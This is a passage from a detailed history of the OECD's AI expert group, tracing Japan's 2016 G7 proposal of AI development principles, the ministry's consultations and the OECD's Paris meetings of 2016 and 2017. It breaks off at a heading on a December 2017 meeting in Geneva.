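# Origins of the OECD AI Group of Experts (AIGO), 2016–2018

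## The OECD, its digital policy committee and the expert group of 2018

The AI Group of Experts at the OECD (AIGO) was an informal advisory group of more than fifty people who worked on principles for artificial intelligence between September 2018 and February 2019. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body in Paris that produces policy analysis and agrees standards, most of which are not legally binding. Its Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP) convened the group to work out what the principles should cover and put a proposal to the committee. Only governments could adopt the principles, first in the committee and then in the OECD's governing Council.

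The group followed two years of international discussion, during which Japan proposed eight draft principles to the other G7 countries in April 2016. On 22 May 2019 the Council adopted the OECD AI Principles, which built on the group's proposal. According to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the OECD's 36 members signed up together with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania.

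### How the OECD makes a standard

An OECD standard starts with analysis by the Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, which gathers evidence and organises meetings where governments can compare experience. If there seems to be a case for common rules, a committee of government delegates negotiates and approves a text. The text then goes to the Council, where ambassadors from the member countries and the European Commission sit. The OECD describes the Council as its overarching decision-making body in its terms of reference for outside AI experts. Once a year, the Council meets at ministerial level.

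The background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the dates of these stages for AI. Staff first organised a foresight forum in 2016 and a conference in 2017, and studied the technology, its economic and social effects, and the initiatives that governments had begun. In May 2018 CDEP agreed to form an expert group, aiming for a draft Recommendation in 2019. The group met four times and delivered a final paper. The committee consulted other OECD bodies, then drew on that paper to develop the draft Recommendation. It approved the final draft at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019 and sent it to the Council, which adopted it two months later.

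The expert group was an extra step between the analysis and the negotiation. In the preamble to the adopted text, the Council acts "On the proposal of the Committee on Digital Economy Policy", wording that does not mention the experts. The OECD's terms of reference for the expert groups that came after AIGO are more explicit. They state that those groups are not official bodies and make no official decisions, and that their participants do not represent the organisation. These rules date from after 2018, but the same document calls the 2018 group "informal", and there is no sign that it had more authority than its successors.

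Participants and staff differ in how strongly they describe the group's influence. The abstract of the group's report says only that the work "informed" the draft Recommendation, while the web page of the OECD's present AI working party says the first experts' proposal "formed the basis" for the principles. The Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard research centre, had two people in the group. Its *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* (2019) says the OECD reviewed the experts' proposals and developed them into the principles. The documents give the stronger wording some support, since the group's report presented a common understanding of an AI system and a framework for the stages of its life, and the adopted Recommendation defines both. Still, all three accounts are consistent with the committee having been free to change what it received.

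The Council adopted a Recommendation, which is not legally binding. It can also adopt Decisions, which bind every member except those that abstain. In the notes to its *Recommendation of the Council concerning Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy* (1980), the OECD describes Recommendations as a political commitment. JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a tracker of AI regulation for lawyers, adds that adhering governments are expected to try to implement what they have signed. The Council instructed CDEP to report on the AI Recommendation five years after its adoption and regularly after that.

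The OECD's privacy guidelines, adopted in 1980, offer the longest test of whether a commitment of this kind changes anything. When the OECD surveyed adhering countries for a 2021 report, every country that answered had privacy legislation. That result somewhat overstates the guidelines' influence, because the preface to the original text (OECD, 1980) lists nine members that had already passed privacy laws and five more with draft bills. Kirby (1991), in *Legal Aspects of Transborder Data Flows*, offers more direct evidence, noting that Australia's Privacy Act of 1988 contains a schedule of principles adapted from the OECD's. Michael Kirby, the Australian judge who chaired the drafting of the guidelines, was hardly a neutral observer, but a statute that adopts the principles is better evidence of influence than a count of countries with laws.

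### The committee and its stakeholder bodies

A Council resolution of 1 April 1982 created the Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP) under the name Committee for Information, Computer and Communications Policy (ICCP). According to the OECD's terms of reference, it later became the Committee on Digital Economy, then CDEP, and in 2024 the Digital Policy Committee. The first change came after July 2013, when the committee was still called the ICCP as it proposed a revision of the privacy guidelines to the Council.

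Its members are delegates whom governments nominate, and much of the detailed work happens in working parties, official sub-groups with subjects of their own such as privacy and security. Four outside bodies also take part:

- Business at OECD, which goes by the initials BIAC, represents companies.
- The Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC) represents organised labour.
- The Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council (CSISAC) brings in campaign groups and other non-profit organisations.
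- The Internet Technical Advisory Committee (ITAC) represents the engineers and standards bodies behind the internet.

Like governments, these bodies can nominate people to expert groups, which gave each of them a way into AIGO. The OECD's list of participants puts people from IBM and Microsoft under BIAC and the managing director of the IEEE, an engineering association, under ITAC. CSISAC's connection with OECD standards went back further. Its *30th Anniversary of the OECD Privacy Guidelines* (2010) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center in Washington, a member of CSISAC's steering committee, gave Kirby an award in January 2010 for his part in the guidelines. The Center's executive director, Marc Rotenberg, later represented CSISAC in AIGO.

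### The privacy guidelines as precedent

Forty years earlier, the OECD had used an expert group to prepare principles for a new technology. Its work on computers and privacy began in 1969 with a study of how public administrations used computers, and a panel of experts on data banks examined the privacy issues. *The OECD Privacy Framework* (OECD, 2013) records that almost 100 people attended a seminar in 1974 and about 300, including people from the private sector, attended a symposium in 1977. By then several countries had passed or were drafting data protection laws, and governments feared that differences between these laws would interrupt the flow of data across borders and damage industries such as banking and insurance.

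According to the explanatory memorandum to the OECD's 1980 guidelines, the OECD set up an ad hoc Group of Experts on Transborder Data Barriers and Privacy Protection early in 1978. Its task was to develop guidelines on basic rules for the flow and protection of personal data, to make national laws easier to harmonise. It was to work closely with the Council of Europe and the European Community and to finish by 1 July 1979. Kirby, then chairman of the Australian Law Reform Commission, chaired the group, and Peter Seipel was its consultant.

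A later book chapter, *International Instruments* (2019), dates the group to 1977 and gives it a second task, a study of the legal and economic problems of non-personal data flows. The memorandum is the better authority on the date, which both it and Kirby give as 1978. The second task is harder to judge, but it may well have been part of the mandate, since a memorandum on privacy guidelines had little reason to discuss it.

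The experts disagreed about a lot. Kirby recalled that Europeans who remembered the misuse of personal files pressed for protection, while the United States put the free flow of information first. He added drily that it was "perhaps only coincidental" that American companies dominated the technology and stood to gain from free flows. On a narrower point, some members wanted to leave room for protecting data about companies. They could not get enough agreement, so the guidelines cover only individuals and leave the rest to each country. Some governments would have preferred a binding convention, and the mandate left that open for later. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers did adopt a binding convention on 17 September 1980.

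The OECD Council adopted the guidelines six days later, on 23 September 1980, nearly fifteen months after the experts' deadline. All member countries accepted them, though Kirby noted "some delay". He called it "something of a miracle" that they emerged at all, a remark the OECD later quoted.

It is less clear which committee submitted the draft to the Council. The OECD says in its online notes that the ICCP proposed both the 1980 adoption and the 2013 revision. But the ICCP did not exist until 1982, and the 1980 text has no proposal clause. The most likely explanation is that the OECD applied the wording of the 2013 revision to both dates.

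The processes of 1978–1980 and 2018–2019 followed broadly the same order. Years of study and large meetings were followed by a temporary group of experts with a written mandate, and then by a non-binding Recommendation of the Council. Both processes concerned a technology on which governments feared they would diverge, or had already begun to.

Kirby's group and AIGO differed in who their members were and how much they drafted. In its 1980 preface the OECD attributes the guidelines to "a group of government experts", and Kirby attended as Australia's representative before his colleagues elected him chairman. Companies could give evidence at the 1977 symposium but had no seats when the drafting began. In 2018 companies, unions and civil society groups all had seats. Kirby's group wrote the guidelines and a long explanatory memorandum, whereas AIGO wrote a proposal that the committee turned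 into a legal text. AIGO's smaller drafting role makes sense if governments wanted to hear from companies and campaigners without letting them write the final text. Wonki Min, the South Korean vice-minister who chaired AIGO, also chaired CDEP, the committee that would receive its proposal.

The AI principles also took less time. The OECD adopted them one year after CDEP's decision, while about two and a half years passed between the creation of Kirby's group and the Council's vote. The privacy experts had to reconcile national statutes already in force, which may explain part of the difference.

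A closer model for AIGO is the 2013 revision of the same guidelines. According to the OECD, the process began in 2011, when the ICCP's Working Party on Information Security and Privacy agreed terms of reference for a review. The working party convened experts from governments, privacy regulators, universities, business, civil society and the internet's technical community, chaired by Jennifer Stoddart, Canada's privacy commissioner. The working party drew up revisions based on the experts' work, the ICCP approved them, and the Council adopted them on 11 July 2013. The procedure in 2018 was almost the same, under the same parent committee. AIGO's mixed membership therefore had a precedent, but using such a group to prepare a standard from nothing was new. The 2013 experts were revising an existing text, and they left its eight basic principles unchanged.

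### Two bodies called AIGO

The name AIGO now usually refers to a different body from the 2018 expert group. In July 2019, encouraged by how the first group had gone, CDEP agreed to create a standing but still informal network of AI experts, which first met in early 2020. In early 2022, CDEP turned the network's group on national AI policies into an official OECD body, the Working Party on Artificial Intelligence Governance, and gave it the initials AIGO.

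Governments nominate the working party's members, who according to the OECD are mainly national officials responsible for AI policy. It directs the committee's programme of work on AI. The four stakeholder bodies take part in the working party, and the network of experts continues alongside it as an informal adviser.

The original AIGO had ended three years before. The World Governments Summit's programme entry for the group's session in Dubai in February 2019, *AIGO expert group meeting in partnership with OECD*, describes it as the group's last meeting. OECD staff have sometimes added a word to identify the original group, as in the record of a later workshop where the OECD refers to "the first AI Group of experts". Without such a word, AIGO usually means the expert group in papers from 2018 and 2019, and the working party in papers on the OECD's current work from 2022 onwards.

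## Japan's proposal to the G7 at Takamatsu, April 2016

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) oversees telecommunications. It approached AI through its work on networks and began its studies in February 2015. By early 2016 its Study Group on AI Networking, a panel of lawyers, economists and engineers, was working on what MIC called AI networking, the connection of AI systems to one another and to other systems over the internet. The panel expected the change to come in four stages. In the first, an AI system works alone and supports people. In the second, AI systems link up and coordinate parts of society automatically. In the third, the networks extend people's own abilities, and in the fourth, people and AI networks coexist. The panel published an interim report on 15 April 2016, two weeks before the G7 ministers met, and a full report on 20 June.

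Because the ministry thought of AI as networked, it had an obvious reason to work with other countries. A company can offer a networked service in one country from servers in another, so purely national rules would miss much of it. Tsuchiya (2018), an MIC official, argued for international discussion for this reason in her presentation *Towards AI Network Society*. She wrote it two years after the proposal, but her explanation fits the 2016 text, in which every principle concerns networked AI.

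Newspapers were reporting the plan by mid-April. The Japan Times, citing unnamed sources, linked it to the recent victory of AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, over a grandmaster, and to concern that AI could one day threaten people. It also reported that the Japanese minister, Sanae Takaichi, would call for deeper discussion involving international organisations such as the OECD, so the OECD was part of the plan before the ministers met. A more dramatic report from Tokyo, Nation Thailand's *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016), described rules with which developers "will have to comply" and emergency stops for AI programs that got out of control. The talk of compliance was wrong, or at least premature, since MIC proposed nothing compulsory at the meeting. Both articles cited an estimate that AI would be worth ¥121 trillion to Japan by around 2045, about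 $1.1 trillion at the exchange rate of the time.

### The eight draft principles

The G7's ministers for information and communications technology (ICT) met in Takamatsu, Japan, on 29 and 30 April 2016. It was their first meeting in 21 years, and AI was a small part of it. The main commitment was to bring another 1.5 billion people online by 2020. The OECD and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, attended as observers.

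Takaichi, who chaired the meeting, presented her proposal on the first day. The handout that went with it, MIC's *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, fits on a single page and gives each principle a line or two:

1. Transparency: ensure that people can explain and verify how the AI network system behaves.
2. User assistance: consider how the system can help users and give them suitable opportunities to choose.
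3. Controllability: ensure that humans can control the system.
4. Security: ensure that the system is robust and dependable.
5. Safety: take care that the system does not endanger the lives or bodies of users and third parties.
6. Privacy: take care that the system does not infringe the privacy of users and third parties.
7. Ethics: respect human dignity and individual autonomy in research and development.
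8. Accountability: answer to users and other stakeholders as a researcher or developer.

MIC asked developers to "ensure" transparency, controllability and security, but only to give "consideration" to user assistance, safety and privacy. The weaker wording seems odd for safety. Perhaps MIC thought that developers could build in a means of control but could not guarantee that nobody would be harmed. The page does not define AI or set out any tests or penalties.

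In the same handout, MIC said it wanted other countries to refer to "OECD guidelines governing privacy, security, and so on" and begin discussing an international guideline that developers would take into account. The 1980 privacy guidelines were a model mainly for the form of the new text, a set of voluntary principles. Some of the content also overlaps, since security and accountability are among the eight principles in the privacy guidelines. The comparison made the OECD a natural place for the project, although MIC did not ask the OECD for anything in the handout.

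### What the G7 agreed

MIC and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (2024), in their *Comments on the Draft AI Guidelines for Business*, cited the Takamatsu meeting as an example of Japan leading the discussion of AI ahead of the rest of the world. Tsuchiya wrote, "The participating countries agreed to her proposal."

She describes a proposal that the G7 take the lead in international discussions aimed at non-binding guidelines. She mentions the eight principles only in a note, as a "tentative proposal" that the ministers received beforehand. Even by her account, the countries agreed to discuss guidelines and did not adopt the principles, and the documents from the meeting support a still narrower claim.

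The ministers adopted three texts, and the two most prominent contain the least about AI. The G7's *Charter for the Digitally Connected World* (2016), which set aims for the next 10 to 15 years, does not mention AI and has only a line about research into "emerging technologies" and their adoption. Paragraph 27 of the Joint Declaration, the Charter's action plan, lists AI with the Internet of Things, big data analytics, 5G and robotics (G7, 2016). The ministers promised to encourage research into all of these and to take account of their "broader societal and economic implications", while "remaining technology neutral". The declaration contains no AI principles and no plan to write any. The proposal may have been left out of the main text because special rules for AI would be hard to reconcile with technology neutrality, but this is a guess, as the ministers gave no reason at their press conference.

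Principles come up only in the annex, a list of projects on which individual members would welcome partners. In one entry, Japan, Germany and Italy "welcome collaboration to study" services that use networked AI, autonomous systems and robotics. They would discuss and share information on "possible principles in development of networked AI" and on its social and economic impacts. The United States, the United Kingdom, France, Canada and the European Union did not put their names to this entry. They agreed in paragraph 32 of the declaration to promote the annex's opportunities for collaboration, but that covered dozens of projects. The AI entry does not include the eight principles or name the OECD.

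Takaichi went further at the closing press conference. In MIC's transcript, *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference* (2016), she says that the G7 should lead and work with the OECD, the ITU and other organisations to assess AI's impact and develop principles for its development. She had already reported on the agreed documents and introduced these remarks as her "impressions of the meeting as Chair". When a reporter later asked about Japan's leadership, she named "Japan, Germany, and OECD" as taking the leading role, without mentioning Italy or the ITU. The difference may not be significant, because the speakers were working through interpreters. But both times she gave the OECD a role in the work on AI that the ministers had not included in any of the three texts.

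Of the other delegations, only the British discussed the subject at the press conference, and only because a reporter from Kyodo News asked. Ed Vaizey, the British minister, called Japan's approach "very sensible" and said his government would like to collaborate with Japan "in refining these principles". This showed interest from a country that had not joined the annex entry, but Vaizey did not accept the principles, and his answer to a journalist committed his government to little. The German and Italian representatives, whose governments had joined the entry, did not mention AI in their remarks.

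All seven countries and the EU agreed, in a political declaration, to encourage AI research and consider its effects. Three of the countries also agreed to study possible principles together. The G7 did not adopt Japan's eight proposed principles or ask the OECD to develop them. After the first day, Takaichi told reporters that she was "generally supported" in calling for further discussion, according to The Japan Times.

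### From eight principles to nine

This mandate was limited, but MIC used it. The G7 reviewed progress on the Takamatsu commitments in December 2016, and Japan, which held that year's presidency, reported the results. MIC's *Follow up Report of the Charter and the Joint Declaration* says that Japan and "some G7 members" plan to promote discussion of development principles through Japan's collaboration with organisations such as the OECD. The word "some" is closer to the annex's wording than to later accounts that describe an agreement. MIC also recommended that Italy, which took over the presidency in 2017, make the study of AI networking one of its priorities. When writing about AI principles, MIC no longer mentioned the ITU and named only the OECD.

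The drafting took place in Tokyo, where MIC convened a new advisory body, the Conference toward AI Network Society, in October 2016 under Osamu Sudoh of the University of Tokyo. The membership lists in its *Draft Report 2017* (2017) show that industry was closely involved. The heads of NTT Data, NEC, Hitachi, Fujitsu and Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary were members, as were a Google policy director and an adviser to IBM Japan. Technology chiefs from several of these companies sat on the subcommittee for the development principles. An association of internet users and a group concerned with technology for older people also had seats, but no trade union did.

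MIC had the OECD in mind from early on. A timeline in its *Report on the Consultation on Issues for the "AI Development Guidelines"* (2017) labels the drafting as preparation for discussion at the OECD and elsewhere. MIC's *Issues for Drafting "AI Development Guidelines" for International Discussion* (2016), which officials prepared in December, already tentatively included a ninth principle, collaboration. MIC then asked for public comments twice, on the main issues from 28 December 2016 to 31 January 2017 and on the draft report from 14 June to 7 July 2017 (*Call for Comments*, 2017).

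MIC held an international forum in Tokyo on 13 and 14 March 2017, between the two consultations, for people from government, industry, universities and civil society in Japan, the United States and Europe. The forum's stated purpose was to advance the discussion at the G7 and the OECD. In its summary, the Conference reported broad support for a non-regulatory, non-binding approach and for building consensus through open, global debate. MIC had organised the forum to promote its own proposal, so it was not a neutral test of opinion.

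The resulting Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions came out on 28 July 2017, according to MIC's *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017). The guidelines kept all eight Takamatsu principles, in a different order, and added a new one, collaboration, at the top. It says developers should pay attention to whether their systems can connect and work with others. The June draft's notes on this principle recommend following international standards, opening up interfaces and licensing essential patents fairly, which are the concerns of a telecommunications ministry. Tsuchiya later presented collaboration as the principle that promotes the benefits of AI, whereas most of the others are meant to reduce its risks.

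The wording also became softer. In 2016 developers were to ensure that humans could control a system, but in 2017 they were only to "pay attention to" its controllability. The transparency and security principles changed in the same way, and developers should now "make efforts" to achieve accountability. The Japanese draft of June 2017 uses equally mild verbs, so translation does not explain the change. Only the ethics principle was not softened, and developers were still to respect human dignity and individual autonomy.

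Other changes made the text more precise, often in ways that suited companies. The safety principle now covered property as well as life and limb, but it applied to physical harm, which a system causes "through actuators or other devices". Transparency now meant that people could verify a system's inputs and outputs and get an explanation of its judgments, as far as was reasonable given the technology and its use. The notes add that developers need not disclose algorithms, source code or training data. This matched the Takamatsu declaration, in which the ministers had opposed making access to the source code of mass-market software a condition of entering a market. The notes on ethics, however, were more demanding than the handout. Under them, developers should take what measures they can against unfair discrimination arising from biased training data, and should bear international human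 rights and humanitarian law in mind.

MIC described the guidelines as soft law, meaning rules that guide conduct without being binding. The 2016 handout does not use the term, but its wording, that developers would take the guidelines "into account", already implied that they would not be binding. In its draft report, the Conference explained that it preferred soft law because it wanted a text that different countries could share, that protected academic freedom and innovation, and that did not place an excessive burden on developers. It also expected to revise the guidelines as the technology changed, which is easier when they are not law.

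### Objections and replies

MIC published summaries of the comments from both consultations, with its replies. The summaries leave out the commenters' names, so an objection on behalf of developers could have come from a company, an academic or an industry association.

The objectors succeeded most clearly on certification. In the first consultation, MIC had suggested that an independent expert body could assess AI systems, using information developers volunteered, and certify that they complied with the principles. Commenters warned that such a scheme would discourage developers and might hold back AI. MIC replied in its *Responses to the Main Comments on the Issues Identified* that it had deleted the idea so that nobody would think it was planning an official scheme with compulsory certification.

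MIC also made concessions on definitions. It had planned to leave AI undefined because researchers disagree about the term, but commenters feared that a vague scope would discourage ordinary software development. The ministry therefore defined AI software as software that can change its own outputs or programs during use by learning from data, information or knowledge, and an AI system as any system containing such software. Commenters had also argued that the developer of a single piece of software could not guarantee its security or controllability in isolation. MIC agreed and applied the principles to whole systems.

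The principle of controllability drew the most serious technical objection. One commenter wrote that it was unclear whether an AI could be stopped safely at all, so the principle was unrealistic and MIC should replace it with one about risks that society could accept. MIC kept the principle but replied that none of the nine principles was a standard to comply with, and that developers should do what their technology allowed and be open about the limits. This is a reasonable answer for a voluntary text, but it weakens the principle, because a developer who admitted being unable to stop a system might still have followed the guidelines.

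MIC made few changes to who and what the guidelines covered. Commenters in the second consultation wanted it to exclude artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, arguing that it was a distant prospect and that including it could restrict research. In *Responses to the Main Comments on the Draft Report 2017*, MIC pointed out that experts disagreed about when general AI might arrive and that it was hard to separate from specialised AI. It added a sentence inviting further debate on the definition but kept the scope unchanged. It also refused to exempt researchers, because research and development often overlap, though work in a closed laboratory or a secure test environment already fell outside the guidelines. MIC marked this second set of replies as a draft, but both sets are annexed to the Conference's final *Report* (2017).

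One commenter wanted stricter rules, including explicit bans on arming AI and on letting it copy itself. MIC answered that its notes on ethics and controllability dealt with those dangers, though as matters for developers to consider rather than as prohibitions. In a later consultation, on principles for the use of AI, another commenter objected to soft law, arguing that improvised guidance was unpredictable and would put off investors. If the government wanted to regulate AI, the commenter said, it should pass a properly designed law. MIC replied that AI was still at an early stage and that legislating now could discourage both its development and its use.

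At least one company, the Japanese machine-learning firm Preferred Networks, raised the problem of definition under its own name. In its *Opinion for the Council on Social Principles of Human-centric AI* (2018), it told a different government panel that people used "AI" for very different things, including a general intelligence that nobody yet knew how to build. The company wanted each discussion to specify which systems it was about, because the answers would depend on the systems.

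## The OECD's AI meetings in Paris, 2016 and 2017

The OECD took up AI through an existing series of meetings. Since 2005 its Technology Foresight Forums had introduced policymakers to new technologies, including cloud computing in 2009, big data in 2012 and the Internet of Things in 2014. CDEP held a forum roughly every two years, and its delegates chose the subject.

For 2016 they chose AI, "with strong support" from MIC, according to the OECD's event page. Andrew Wyckoff, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, opened the forum by thanking the ministry for encouraging the organisation to look at AI policy. Wonki Min, who later chaired CDEP, also traced the event to early interest from MIC, according to Carlos Guerrero's account of a session in December 2017. Japan was probably the theme's main sponsor, but there were other reasons to choose AI. AlphaGo had won at least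 ten years sooner than experts expected, and the White House and the British Parliament had taken up the subject.

### The foresight forum of 17 November 2016

The forum lasted half a day. The OECD's *Summary of the CDEP Technology Foresight Forum* (2017) covers talks by eleven invited speakers, none of them from a trade union. Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft sent one each, and three came from Japanese institutions, one of whom spoke by video from Tokyo. The others were two academics, a consultant and Cyrus Hodes of The Future Society, a group at Harvard's Kennedy School.

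The OECD had planned to discuss only "applied AI", meaning systems for specific tasks, but general AI came up anyway. Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath, called it a myth. She argued from combinatorics that even an agent with only a few actions to choose from at each step soon faces more possible plans than it could ever examine. A year later she gave the example of chess, which has more possible 35-move games than there are atoms in the universe. People cope by passing on the solutions they find, and machine learning draws on these shared solutions. Bryson added that designers restrict each system to the actions that make sense for its purpose.

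Several participants felt that policymakers could not ignore general AI, even if it was hypothetical. Their position was closer to Bryson's than it sounds. Her argument rules out a machine that could work out everything, but human intelligence faces the same limits, so the argument does not show that machines could never match people. She also told the forum that there were few limits to what AI would be able to do.

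Transparency was one of the strongest themes. Participants wanted people to be able to find out what an AI system had inferred about them and to challenge the resulting decision. But some systems are too complex for anyone to follow, even with full access to the code, so some participants preferred to aim for "explainability" or "understandability". Tatsuya Kurosaka of Keio University suggested "reasonable transparency", in which users and experts would work out together how a system behaves in ordinary and extraordinary conditions. Lynette Webb of Google said that there was currently a trade-off between a model's accuracy and how well people could understand it. Bryson disputed this trade-off the following year, saying that systems that are easier to understand are also easier to debug. The choice of word mattered for any future principle, because a developer could meet a demand for transparency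 by publishing code that nobody understands, but would have to do more to explain a decision.

The consultant Olivier Ezratty reported that forecasts of AI's effect on jobs varied enormously. He thought repetitive work was most at risk, and his list included doctors as well as cashiers and drivers. Hodes asked whether new jobs would replace the old ones or mass unemployment would follow, and said governments might have to consider a universal income. Bryson doubted that AI would cause unemployment, because people who earn money spend it and so create work for others. She expected inequality to be the bigger problem, since AI would let employers hire less skilled people.

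The OECD reports a general view that AI could not usefully become a legal person or bear responsibility for its decisions, and it names no speaker who disagreed. Bryson made the main argument, which was that companies could use robots with legal personality to escape liability and avoid tax. She recommended a set of British principles under which a robot is an ordinary product with a legal owner.

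### Japan's principles and Carblanc's plan

Susumu Hirano, a professor of policy studies at Chuo University, had less than ten minutes to present the eight Takamatsu principles to the delegates. He explained AI networking, described the principles as modelled on the OECD's privacy guidelines, and applied them to a driverless car that must choose between protecting its passengers and keeping total casualties down. He also said that the countries at Takamatsu had agreed with Japan's proposal to formulate principles, which overstated what the ministers had adopted.

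Four weeks later, Hirano (2016) described the event to MIC's Conference toward AI Network Society in *OECD (経済協力開発機構) 技術予測フォーラム 報告*. He reported that the room was so full that people stood, although he had heard that it usually had many empty seats. He felt that the mood was broadly in favour of the eight principles, and that speakers from the floor seemed to recognise the importance of transparency, ethics and controllability in particular.

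Hirano was reporting on his own talk, and his audience was the body whose work he had presented. The OECD does not mention any endorsement of the principles in its summary, but it does say that participants encouraged it to develop general AI guidelines. In the same passage, several participants called on policymakers to bring stakeholders together to discuss "AI networking". Since that was MIC's own term, the Japanese speakers were probably among them.

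Anne Carblanc, head of the OECD's digital economy division, closed the forum with a plan for the OECD to do analytical work on AI in 2017 and convene a multistakeholder discussion that September. If CDEP's members agreed, the OECD could then consider developing guidance or a draft Council Recommendation during 2018. The text would build on work under way in countries such as Japan, the United States and the United Kingdom, and on private or research initiatives such as the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies had recently founded.

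Hirano's version of the plan was more definite and gave Japan a larger role. He told MIC that the OECD would take Japan's proposal into account and discuss the matter with member countries at a joint OECD–Japan symposium in September or October 2017 and at CDEP in November. If they responded positively, the OECD wanted to start work towards a Recommendation in 2018.

Both versions left the decision to the members, but in the OECD's version, guidance was an alternative to a Recommendation, and Japan's work was one source among several. The OECD's wording is the better evidence of what Carblanc promised, because the invited speakers reviewed the summary before publication. But Hirano seems to have known more about the practical arrangements, since the joint conference and the committee meeting took place in October and November, as he had said. The date for a Recommendation later slipped.

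### The G7 at Turin, September 2017

A month before the joint conference, the G7's ministers for ICT and industry met in Turin under Italy's presidency. In their declaration, which Tsuchiya quoted in her presentation, they "share the vision of human-centric A.I. which drives innovation and growth". Carblanc had already spoken at the OECD in 2016 of a consensus on human-centric AI.

The G7 (2017) developed the idea in Annex 2 to the declaration, dated 26 September, but did not define it. The ministers came closest when they said that AI should advance "in harmony with our laws, our policies and our values", which left each government to decide what that required. They acknowledged that policymakers, industry and civil society needed to understand the economic, ethical and legal issues, and that workers would need new skills. They also noted discussions about accountability, transparency, privacy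 and safety, and wanted to explore approaches to regulation that involved all stakeholders.

The ministers credited the Takamatsu meeting with starting the debate and cited MIC's guidelines as an example of the exchange of views that followed, but they did not propose to draft common principles, an idea that had appeared in the G7's Takamatsu text. In their last sentence they looked forward to more dialogue and a better understanding of AI cooperation, "supported by the OECD". The G7 as a whole had now given the OECD a modest part in the work on AI. In 2016 only Takaichi, speaking as chair, had done so.

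In *Artificial intelligence*, an article published two days before the Paris conference, OECD deputy secretary-general Douglas Frantz wrote that the G7 had "mandated" the OECD to help ensure an informed dialogue that would raise awareness of human-centric AI (Frantz, 2017). But in the annex the ministers promise to do this themselves, beginning "We will play our role", and mention the OECD only in the following sentence. A G7 mandate would have given the conference more weight, but the OECD had been planning one since November 2016.

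### The conference of October 2017

The conference "AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies" took place in Paris on 26 and 27 October 2017, a month later than Carblanc had planned. The OECD organized it jointly with the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), according to the ministry's *Holding International Conferences on AI (Jointly Organized by OECD and MIC)* (2017). MIC told its advisers that December that French and Japanese experts had also held a separate symposium on AI in Paris on 25 October.

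The conference was far larger than the forum. CSISAC (2017) counted more than 40 speakers, and participants came from labour ministries, data protection authorities, consumer agencies and space agencies as well as the usual digital policy departments. Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, gave the opening address by video and joked that he was the first knowledge worker to lose his job to AI. In his article for the conference, *Artificial Intelligence*, Kasparov (2017) wrote that machines taking over human labour was "good news" and had been happening throughout the history of civilisation.

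Speakers first reviewed the state of research, especially machine learning, and described uses of AI in scientific discovery, satellite data and music. A full day of policy discussions followed, covering jobs, privacy, transparency, safety and liability. The OECD (2018) published a summary of about 33 pages in August 2018, after CDEP had decided to form the expert group. CDEP delegates had already heard the results in November 2017, when OECD staff presented them at the committee's meeting, as MIC recorded.

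In the abstract of that summary, the OECD reports "broad agreement" that the rapid development of AI called for national and international policy frameworks involving all stakeholders. Policy should encourage the use of AI for innovation, growth and jobs, with safeguards to keep it human-centric. The main concerns were transparency and oversight, algorithmic discrimination and privacy abuses, along with new questions about liability and safety. *OECD Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Perset and Nishigata, 2018), a presentation to parliamentarians by two OECD analysts, sums up the findings of both Paris meetings in two lines: AI was changing the economy and society "deeper & faster than expected", and governments should move fast too.

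Participants agreed fairly easily on a "framework", since the word could cover anything from voluntary guidelines to new laws. They disagreed more about jobs. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the labour market* (2017), Stuart Elliott of the US National Academies had asked a group of AI experts how far existing technology could answer the literacy and numeracy questions in the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills. He concluded that only 11 per cent of adults were above the level that AI was close to reproducing. The figure depended on the experts' judgement, as no machine had taken the test.

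Frank Levy, an economist at MIT, worried more about the near future. Technology was already reducing the share of routine, medium-skilled jobs, and he thought the political reaction would largely determine how countries adopted AI. Young Tae Kim of the International Transport Forum replied to the pessimists that people notice lost jobs more than new ones. James Hairston of Facebook agreed that AI could complement workers and wanted governments to invest in skills. Elliott supported the investment but doubted it would be enough. He knew of no large education programme that had brought even half of adults above the level computers had already reached. If he was right, governments would have to consider social protection as well as retraining.

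### What business, labour and civil society wanted

In the blog post *Why intelligent machines also need smart policies*, Zahn, a former OECD consultant, reports that business representatives wanted governments to make policy for existing technology and warned against writing it for science fiction. Firms were still struggling with practical problems, such as getting software to understand what people say to it. Speakers thought many existing rules on safety, security and privacy remained relevant but would need adapting.

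The trade unions agreed about the technology. TUAC (2017) told its members after the conference that general AI was still far away and that the systems in use were narrow ones, such as online translation. But it drew a different conclusion and wanted the OECD to work on ethical and operational standards for AI, including "regulatory parameters". It also asked for a "just transition", an idea unions had developed for climate policy, under which governments would protect workers from job losses and weaker rights as AI spread. It wanted productivity gains to be shared fairly and unions to be included in the OECD's future discussions. At the closing session, Anna Byhovskaya of TUAC also raised concerns about market concentration and data ownership.

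Marc Rotenberg spoke for CSISAC in the same session. He called for algorithmic transparency, which CSISAC saw as the way to make AI democratically accountable, and urged the OECD to develop a comprehensive policy framework similar to its privacy guidelines. Japan had also pointed to those guidelines as a model at Takamatsu, but MIC valued them as a voluntary text, whereas CSISAC wanted a way to hold users of algorithms to account. The guidelines could serve as a precedent for both aims because they were voluntary but had influenced national laws.

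The technical community was more cautious about openness. According to CSISAC, ITAC's representative said that open access could not always be granted and suggested standards and certification for algorithms instead. MIC had already dropped certification from its own guidelines.

Frantz closed the conference by noting a consensus on the need for a broad conversation with many stakeholders. CSISAC also reported that the chair had called the OECD the right forum for developing a policy framework. CSISAC had just asked the OECD to develop one, so it had an interest in recording the remark. The chair could not commit CDEP's members in any case.

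### Geneva, December 2017

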